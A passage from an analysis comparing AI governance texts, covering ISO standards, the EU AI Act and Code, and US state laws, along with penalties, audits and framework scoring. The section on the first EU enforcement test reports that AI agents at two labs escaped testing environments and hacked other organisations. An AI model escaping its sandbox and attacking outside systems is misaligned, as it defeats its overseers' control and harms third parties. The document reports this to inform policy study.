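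Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates. CEPA cautions that these don't guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. It also notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft's certificates cover only parts of their AI operations. Clause 4 lets a company choose what its certificate covers, so the scope is the first thing to read. For example, a certificate for a cloud platform gives no information about the team training the company's next model.

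### Guidance standards

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the guidance in ISO 31000 to AI by fitting its steps to the AI system life cycle and describing common sources of AI risk, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*. Both standards consist of recommendations, so they typically use "should" where ISO/IEC 42001 uses "shall".

Nobody can properly certify a company to a standard that only gives guidance. ISO warns that ISO 31000, its risk management standard, "cannot be used for certification purposes". The IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, ruled out accredited certification to the 2009 edition in its 2017 resolution *Certification to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management*. The resolution described any certification as a misuse of the standard.

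Guidance can still look strict in a crosswalk because it is often more detailed than the requirements. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led memo (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), lists what ISO/IEC 23894 tells organisations to consider when they set risk criteria, including how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep the measurements consistent, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. These items are guidance, so a company could ignore all of them without breaching any requirement.

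Guidance in a standard can become binding when another text refers to it. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its use of standards in its framework and then follow that framework. If a developer's framework promised to set its criteria by the method in ISO/IEC 23894, California could arguably enforce that recommendation as a duty.

### Why clause-by-clause crosswalks mislead

Dhiman examined how ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST fit together. He concluded that the crosswalks in common use are incomplete and sometimes misleading because they hide three differences. First, the Act is binding law, while the NIST framework is voluntary guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard open to certification. Second, the Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, while the ISO standard covers an organisation's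 processes. Third, the Act assigns many systems to a risk class based on a list of purposes, while under the other two the organisation assesses risk in context. Dhiman's argument is conceptual and he doesn't measure how often crosswalks go wrong, but a real crosswalk illustrates the problem.

NIST published a crosswalk between its framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs the framework's item on procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" with an ISO entry on "AI system operation and monitoring". A company could monitor a running system well without any plan for retiring it. The ISO entry also comes from Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls. The crosswalk is useful for finding related passages, but a pairing doesn't show that a company meeting one text has met the other.

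Terms that have different meanings in different documents cause further false matches. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "risk evaluation" in the standards means comparing the estimated risk with the organisation's criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. In AI companies' safety frameworks, "evaluation" usually means testing the model. A crosswalk that matched the two by name would put a test of a model's hacking ability in the same row as a decision about whether a risk is acceptable. The standards also differ in how they define "risk" itself. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the medical-device standard ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

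The most serious false match concerns how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 requires only that an organisation have criteria for judging risk and apply them, and the organisation decides how much risk those criteria allow. A table row headed "risk criteria" would hide this, because the EU Code, SB 53 and ISO/IEC 42001 all address such criteria and would each get a tick.

### Risk acceptance, from the requirement to the audit

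ISO sells the text of ISO/IEC 42001, so most free accounts of its clauses come from firms that sell audits, software or advice. Cyberday, a compliance-software company, describes clause 6.1.2 as requiring a documented method that gives repeatable and valid results. The organisation estimates each risk's likelihood and its consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, then compares the result with criteria it has already set. Schellman, an assessment firm, gives much the same description. Speeki adds that the criteria depend on the organisation's own appetite for risk and that the organisation may use numbers or words.

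Suppose a company scores each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and accepts any risk that scores 12 or less. It scores the risk that criminals will use its coding model to write ransomware at 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity. The result is 12, so the company accepts the risk and adds no safeguards. A rival with the same model and the same scores but a limit of 6 has to treat the risk, yet both companies can pass the audit.

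| Step | What the company decides | What an auditor can fault |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | The limit of 12 | No limit, or one the company chose after seeing the scores |
| Assessing the risk | The scales and the method | Two teams using the method get very different scores; nobody considered the ransomware's victims |
| Comparing the score with the limit | Nothing, once it has set the limit | Staff accept a risk that scores 15 as if it were within the limit |
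| Treating the risk | Which safeguards to use | The Statement of Applicability includes a control that nobody put in place |
| Repeating the assessment | The interval | The next assessment is overdue |

The most important rule here is that a company must set its criteria before it sees the results. The advice site ISO 42001 Consultant says that setting the limit afterwards is a common failure that auditors recognise immediately, but it gives no figures, so "common" is only a consultant's impression. Without the rule, a company could raise its limit from 10 to 12 on learning that the ransomware risk scored 12, and could accept any other risk the same way.

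The auditor can't reject 12 just for being too high, but can challenge it indirectly, because the method has to be consistent with the company's AI policy. If that policy promised not to release any model that gives criminals substantial help, the auditor could ask how a limit of 12 fits the promise. A company with a vague policy wouldn't face that question.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the EU Code lets the company set the level of acceptable risk, but it leaves the company less discretion afterwards. The Code requires measurable tiers for the main risks, a justification to the AI Office and a halt if the risk is unacceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a halt. When a risk exceeds the limit, the company treats it, and management can then accept whatever risk remains.

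### What company frameworks and risk standards each lack

In their memo, Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk-management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and some from product safety and medical devices. They did not focus on ISO/IEC 42001, because risk management is only one part of it. They compared the frameworks and standards on assigning responsibility, setting criteria, and identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks.

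| Point compared | Company frameworks | Risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of dangerous capability that trigger safeguards | Criteria required or recommended, but no AI capability levels |
| Reasons for the criteria | Rarely explicit | Factors to consider when setting them |
| Which risks to assess | A short list chosen in advance | A broad search for risks, with no fixed list |
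| Link from test results to risk | Usually unclear | Analysis should lead to an estimate of likelihood and severity |
| Incident reporting | Present in some | Not explicit in ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
| Testing by outsiders | Present in some | Rare |
| Limits of knowledge | Seldom mentioned | Part of identifying risks |

The frameworks don't connect test results to risk, which is a serious gap. If a model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks and the company's threshold is 50 percent, the model passes, but the result doesn't show how many more attacks to expect or how much damage they would do. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether the 50 percent threshold was cautious or reckless. Ziosi and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the tiers for different dangers represent equal risk, so a company's fourth level for biological weapons may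 be far more or less dangerous than its fourth level for automated AI research.

Companies gave few reasons for their thresholds. Anthropic, among the most explicit, said its AI Safety Levels loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. This explains why there are levels, but not why a particular ability belongs in one level rather than the next.

The standards have a matching weakness in that neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 sets a numerical limit on risk. A company that adopted them would have to think harder about its own limit but could still choose a bad one. The memo's aviation example partly obscures this. It contrasts the companies' mostly verbal thresholds with aviation's numerical limit on catastrophic accidents, but a regulator sets that limit.

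The frameworks are stricter on incident reporting than the general risk standards. ISO/IEC 42001's control on incidents covers a plan for informing the system's users, which is a much weaker duty than SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting to the state. A crosswalk could still list both under "incident reporting".

These findings also matter for comparing laws, because SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding. If the framework never connects test results to likelihood and severity, the state has little basis under the law for demanding that the company do so. The memo is less reliable as evidence of what companies do, because Ziosi and colleagues worked from published frameworks and accept that companies may record more internally. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since then.

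### Why the EU wrote a different standard

The AI Act has a separate set of duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 17 requires these providers to have a quality management system. The European Commission decided against using ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement, because the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the system the Act requires.

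*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in fifty may be a small problem for the employer but a large one for the rejected applicant. The JRC also wanted standards to cover the product throughout its life, since a well-run organisation can still sell a dangerous product. It added that documents containing only guidance can't give companies a presumption of conformity, which rules out ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894.

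The first criticism is a little too broad for ISO/IEC 42001, which does require organisations to consider consequences for individuals and society. It is fairer as a criticism of the discretion the standard leaves to organisations, which still decide how much harm to those people is acceptable. The JRC itself thought some of the standard's clauses were worth reusing.

The British Standards Institution notes in its webinar slides (BSI, 2026) that Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the law, including the checks a product must pass before sale. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 provides one.

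CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, therefore wrote EN 18286. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft they released for comment as prEN 18286, explains that quality can mean compliance with the EU AI Act's requirements for providers. That leaves a company much less room to define success for itself. The draft has clauses on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, and an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001.

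The two bodies approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the necessary decision in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to conform with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

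An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties. Dhiman gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The companion standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was still a working draft early in 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a target of the last quarter of 2026 for completing the remaining standards.

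The letters "EN" in a standard's name mean that the European bodies have adopted it, which analysts can mistake for a presumption of conformity. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, for example, lists ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Only a reference in the Official Journal creates the presumption, so a crosswalk should record whether each standard has such a reference.

EN 18286 is also no substitute for the EU Code, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that built a hiring product on its own frontier model could have to deal with both. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but the JRC notes that the Commission's request to the standards bodies left these models out. According to MLex, the Commission is holding back such standards to test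 the Code first. The Code can't be compared with a European standard for frontier models until one has been drafted.

### Where process standards are stricter

ISO/IEC 42001 covers more than the codes and statutes in some ways. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a start-up with a small model has to meet the same requirements for certification as Google. It also requires the organisation to look for risks beyond a set list. SB 53 does not address the risk of a model giving dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time, because no single incident would reach 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company whose management system covered that model would have to assess the risk. The one large exception is that the company can leave the model outside the system's scope.

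Another strength of the ISO standard is repeated checking. A certified company audits itself at planned intervals, management reviews the results, and an outside auditor returns every year. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework but no audit, and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. A company that wrote good procedures and then let them lapse would probably be caught sooner under the ISO standard. But the yearly audit wouldn't correct a bad risk limit. In the ransomware example, the auditor could confirm every year that the company had accepted no risk above 12, even if that limit was too high.

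The EU Code includes some of the same internal checks as the ISO standards. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Ziosi and colleagues found that most company frameworks were vague about resources or didn't mention them, so the Code's resource requirement fills a gap with an idea from the older standards.

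Standards for particular products can be stricter still. Under ISO 14971, a medical-device maker that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically evaluate how the differences between the devices could lead to hazardous situations. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models depends partly on there being no known difference that would materially increase the risk, so an AI company may be able to rely partly on not having found one.

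## Weighing legal force, enforcement and checking

The EU Code and the Seoul commitments are both voluntary, but a company that ignores the Seoul commitments risks only bad publicity, while one that ignores the EU Code may have to defend itself against a fine under the AI Act. Sorting texts into "binding" and "voluntary" hides this difference, as well as differences in enforcement among binding texts. Schwab and colleagues found that 22 percent of provisions in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, but this figure does not show how many of those provisions anyone enforces.

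### Four questions behind "binding or voluntary"

The force of codes, laws and standards is easier to compare when the analyst asks separately whether there is a legal duty, who can enforce it, who checks whether companies comply, and what penalties a breach can carry.

| Text | Is there a legal duty? | Who can enforce it? | Who checks compliance? | What can a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
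| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | European Commission | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher; limits on selling the model |
| EU Code | No duty to sign, but Article 55 applies either way | The Commission, through Article 55 | The AI Office, starting from the documents signatories send it | No separate fine, but the company loses its easiest way to show compliance |
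| California SB 53 | Yes | Attorney general only | No official routinely; incident reports, employees and public documents provide leads | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Attorney general | A state office receives reports | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yes | Attorney general only | A private auditor every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
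| Seoul commitments | No | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract or law requires it | The certification body, for certified companies | The certification body, every year | Loss of the certificate |
| White House accord | No | Nobody | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board | Bad publicity and perhaps the administration's displeasure |

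Companies have no legal duty to follow ISO/IEC 42001, but an outside auditor visits certified companies every year. SB 53 creates legal duties but does not assign any official to routinely check whether companies follow their frameworks.

SB 53 also imposes duties on some developers without setting penalties for breaking them. The enacted text in AGORA requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue that never published a transparency report would break the law but face no fine under the act. The attorney general might find a remedy in another California law.

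The act's most detailed enforcement rules protect employees, who are often best placed to notice a breach. An employee who works on risk and is punished for reporting a breach can sue, ask for a court order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

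### The EU Code's mixed status

Signing the EU Code is optional, but Article 55 of the Act applies whether or not a company signs. Under the passage of the Act that METR quotes, if a company such as Meta doesn't sign, the Commission assesses whether its alternative measures are good enough.

The Commission's guidelines suggest that a provider that has not signed the Code compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Signatories mainly gain predictability, since they know in advance what kind of evidence the Commission expects.

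The Code clearly has more legal force than the Seoul commitments, so labelling both "voluntary" is misleading. Calling the Code "binding" is also misleading, because the Commission cannot fine a signatory simply for missing one of its measures. Suppose a signatory gives its external evaluators five business days with a model instead of the 20 the Code suggests. To fine the company, the Commission would have to find that it had failed a duty in the Act itself, such as the duty to evaluate the model, and the company could argue that five days were enough.

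In California, a large developer that promises 20 days in its framework but allows only five has broken the law directly. A broken promise therefore leads to a penalty in fewer steps in California than in the EU, although the penalty is far smaller.

### Penalties for a provider with $10 billion in turnover

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, a provider with $10 billion in annual turnover can be fined up to 3 percent of that, or $300 million. That is about eleven days of the provider's sales, while the SB 53 maximum for one violation is less than an hour's sales.

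| Text | Maximum for a first violation | Share of $10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as drafted in summer 2025 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | 0.01% |
| RAISE, as first passed | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | 0.01% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% |

The EU maximum is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation, but SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a company promised a weekly security review and skipped it for a year, the state might claim one violation or 52. Even for 52 violations, the penalty would be at most $52 million, about a sixth of the European maximum.

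The ratio also depends on the company's size. For a company with $1 billion in turnover, the EU maximum would be $30 million, or 30 times California's. A flat cap like California's deters the richest companies least, and they are also the most likely to train the most capable models.

Maximum fines are a poor guide to likely ones, and a company deciding whether to skip a requirement would also consider the chance of getting caught. If the EU and California each imposed their maximum fine for a single violation, the expected penalty would be higher in the EU unless a violation were more than 300 times as likely to be fined in California. The first EU cases are at such an early stage that any estimate of these chances would be a guess.

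Lost sales may cost a provider more than a fine in the EU, because the Commission can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the $10 billion company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing them all would cost it about $167 million a month, which would exceed the maximum fine after two months. SB 53 does not give California the power to order such restrictions, withdrawals or recalls.

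Illinois limits market access, but only weakly. From 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. According to METR, the state may charge a developer that operates without one $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, which is very little for a $10 billion company.

### Audits in California and Illinois

California's legislature considered a much stronger checking system before it passed SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the 16 July hearing, sets out amendments that would have required yearly third-party audits. The governor's expert working group had argued that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their models, and the committee added that the public shouldn't rely on companies to assess themselves.

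The objections to audits were mostly practical. Commenters on the working group's draft had pointed out that there were few established evaluators, no agreed evaluation standards, and barriers to accessing the models. The committee responded by delaying the audits until 2030.

The audit clause was still in the bill in late August, when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) listed it as section 22757.14, but it was gone by the 5 September version. In the enacted law, section 22757.14 covers the Department of Technology's yearly advice on definitions, so August citations to that number now lead to an unrelated provision.

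The committee's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, lists cuts made "to address opposition concerns", starting with the audits. Other cuts reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took risk assessments for internal use out of the public disclosure rules. A crosswalk that compared only the framework duties in the two versions would not show how much these changes weakened checking and punishment.

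The final version of New York's RAISE Act does not mandate audits, although the July analysis says it does. The analysis's footnote links to a version of the bill marked "amendment A". Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) likewise finds no equivalent in California or New York.

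A company violates the Illinois act if it doesn't get an audit. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, explain material deviations, recommend corrections and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

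Suppose a company's framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent. The auditor can check that the test took place, that the released model scored 59 percent, and that the company published a summary of the result. The act doesn't direct the auditor to assess whether the test is good or whether a model that scores 59 percent is safe.

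Even so, a procedural audit could make the existing penalties matter more. If the attorney general would learn of one breach in 20 without audits and one in two with them, the expected penalty for a violation carrying a $1 million penalty would rise from $50,000 to $500,000 under the same cap. An auditor would also have to interpret unclear promises, like the one in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the record would include a second interpretation besides the company's.

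The auditor's independence has limits. The act bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and forbids tying their pay to what they find. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. The company can also restrict copying and require the auditor to work on its premises, which is reasonable for protecting secrets but could slow the audit.

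### The White House accord and its deadlines

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Meta's signature is notable because it refused to sign the EU Code. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

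- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the reports.

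The accord says companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Taken literally, this is a demanding promise, because to "ensure" something, companies would have to achieve the result. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

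The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the White House published deadlines that the administration's AI task force had agreed with the six companies. They are listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
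| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by appointing an auditor on 30 December and then wait years for the first report. The promise about the board is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. The standards due in January are "minimum internal standards", so each company may be writing the standards that its own auditor will apply.

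The accord and the Illinois act also differ in the qualifications they require of auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but the question is still a good one. The accord asks for an "independent" auditor, while the Illinois act also requires auditors to be competent in the safety of frontier models and to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

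The accord's audit demands more than the one in Illinois, though. The accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether safety controls work, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures. The accord's signatories also have to hire their auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins. On auditing, the accord is more demanding than all three state laws but has less legal force, so its ranking depends on which of the two is compared.

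SB 53 can give the accord some legal force, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a large developer falsely announced that it had hired an auditor to check its biosecurity controls. California could seek a penalty for the false statement, but not for the failure to hire. If the developer had also written the promise to hire an auditor into its SB 53 framework, the failure to hire would be a violation too.

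### The first enforcement test in the EU

The European Commission's new powers are already facing their first test, Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and hacked other organisations. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews for the companies' names. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

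Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. This is a small piece of evidence that voluntary cooperation may not give a regulator all the information it thinks it needs. Under the AI Act, a provider can be fined just for answering a formal request with incomplete or misleading information.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

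The Act may not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. Bloomberg's sources say instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, no duty applied, and the $300 million maximum fine is irrelevant here. An analyst should establish what a provision covers, as far as possible, before counting a large fine toward its strictness.

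### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

How much legal force adds depends partly on whether companies keep voluntary promises. The most direct study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier set of eight promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. It uses a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

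In this study, a company could have good security and still score zero if it disclosed nothing that earned points. Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish details that would help a thief. The low score on weight security is better evidence that outsiders can't verify the promise than that companies broke it. The 2023 promises were also brief, so the rubric's details reflect the researchers' judgement of what keeping them would involve.

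The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published one, out of 20 signatories, so at least eight had missed the deadline. Some of these were not training models near the frontier and may have seen little need for a framework, but the commitments made no exception for such companies. No authority could penalise the signatories that missed the deadline.

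Neither result shows how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. Some of the twelve would probably have published a framework anyway, since a company that already planned to publish one loses nothing by promising to. Estimating how much legal force adds would also require a similar score for compliance with a binding AI law, and none exists. Voluntary promises have another weakness, which Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 shows: a company can change them once they become hard to keep.

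### Whether force should multiply the other components

An analyst who wants a single score has to decide how to combine force with scope, demand and discretion. Adding the scores for each works badly, because a large fine can make up for a duty that requires very little. A law that fined providers 3 percent of turnover for failing to publish their web address, and required nothing else, would get a fairly high total.

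Multiplication avoids this, because a rule that demands almost nothing still scores close to zero even if the fine for breaking it is large. It is also the right method for predicting how a provider will behave if it does only what someone can make it do. The Seoul pledge to withhold dangerous models would have no effect on such a provider, because no one can enforce it.

But giving voluntary texts a legal force of zero would score the Seoul commitments the same as no commitments at all, which doesn't fit the evidence. Twelve companies published frameworks, at least some of them probably because they had promised to. A zero would also rank California's duty to list the languages a model supports above a pledge not to release a model that could cause a catastrophe. The analyst could use a small positive number instead, but the studies don't show whether it should be 0.1 or 0.5. Because force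 multiplies everything else, a voluntary text's final score would be five times higher with 0.5 than with 0.1.

Legal force also varies within a text. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that withholds its transparency report but not a smaller developer that does the same, so a single number for the whole act would be wrong for one of them. An analyst who does multiply should do so separately for each provision and state which kind of company the result describes.

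Within force, it makes more sense to multiply the scores for penalties, detection and the power to bring a case. A fine deters nobody if no one discovers breaches, and discovering them achieves little if no one can bring a case. Adding the scores could give SB 53 credit for its penalties even on promises that outsiders cannot check. The exception is that a company may still lose customers or staff when a breach becomes public, even if no one can enforce the rule.

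For most purposes, it is better to show legal force alongside the other components without combining them. A Californian who wants to know what protects them today needs to know that nobody can enforce the accord's audit. A legislator looking for wording to copy can ignore that, because the new law would have its own penalties. The legislator would care much more that checks under the accord cover whether safety controls work, while those under the Illinois act cover only whether the company followed its procedures.

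## Turning coded provisions into scores

Comparing a dozen texts provision by provision produces hundreds of coded cells, and few people will read them all. A score is easier to use, but whoever builds it must choose a scale, define what earns each mark, set weights, combine the marks and check whether a second coder would give the same ones. Each of these choices can change which text is rated stricter. Three recent designs show how, although they score company frameworks or whole countries rather than individual codes and statutes.

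### Scales and written anchors

The simplest scale is yes or no. Coders seldom disagree when they use it, but provisions that differ in strictness can get the same score. For example, SB 53 and the EU Code would both get a yes on outside evaluation, though a company can satisfy SB 53 by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. A hundred-point scale is too fine, because nobody can explain why a provision deserves 63 rather than 61. Most designs therefore use five to seven levels.

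An anchor is a written description of what earns a particular mark. Without anchors, coders tend to mark each text against the last one they read. The following anchors are an illustration for one duty, the use of external evaluators, and the last column applies them to the three texts in the coding sheet:

| Mark | Anchor | Texts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The text doesn't mention external evaluators | None |
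| 1 | The provider must explain its use of them, but may use none | SB 53, Seoul commitments |
| 2 | The provider must use them or give its reasons for not doing so | None |
| 3 | The provider must use them, the text defines independence, and exemptions have stated conditions | EU Code |
| 4 | As for 3, and a regulator must approve the evaluator and any exemption | None |

These anchors deliberately leave out penalties and legal status. If a mark of 4 also required a binding law, the EU Code would lose marks for being voluntary both here and in the score for force.

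The anchors also don't space the marks evenly. Moving from 1 to 2 requires a company to justify itself, while moving from 3 to 4 gives a regulator a veto. There is no reason to think these steps are the same size, but anyone who averages the marks assumes they are.

### SaferAI's study of twelve company frameworks

SaferAI, the organisation that Campos founded, applied a much longer list of criteria to company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. It gives a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks.

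The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how it sets and measures acceptable levels of risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they judged more important.

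| Mark | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | Partial coverage with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because the researchers thought that distinguishing silence from a passing mention required more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers.

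A framework gets a lower mark for saying that a company "may consider" doing something than for saying that it "will" do it. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let outsiders know in advance what the company will do, and that discretionary wording makes this harder. For some criteria, outside audits can make up for the lack of a firm commitment. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted documents, so it lost marks on several criteria.

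The scores were low:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
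| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, which means that much of the shortfall involves things that at least one company has already promised. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers. Those five may have something to learn from the others, or ambitious promises may just be easier to make when a company's models are less capable and nobody is pressing it for results.

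Scores on some criteria were low for nearly every company. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks. None stated its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent, and the median for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

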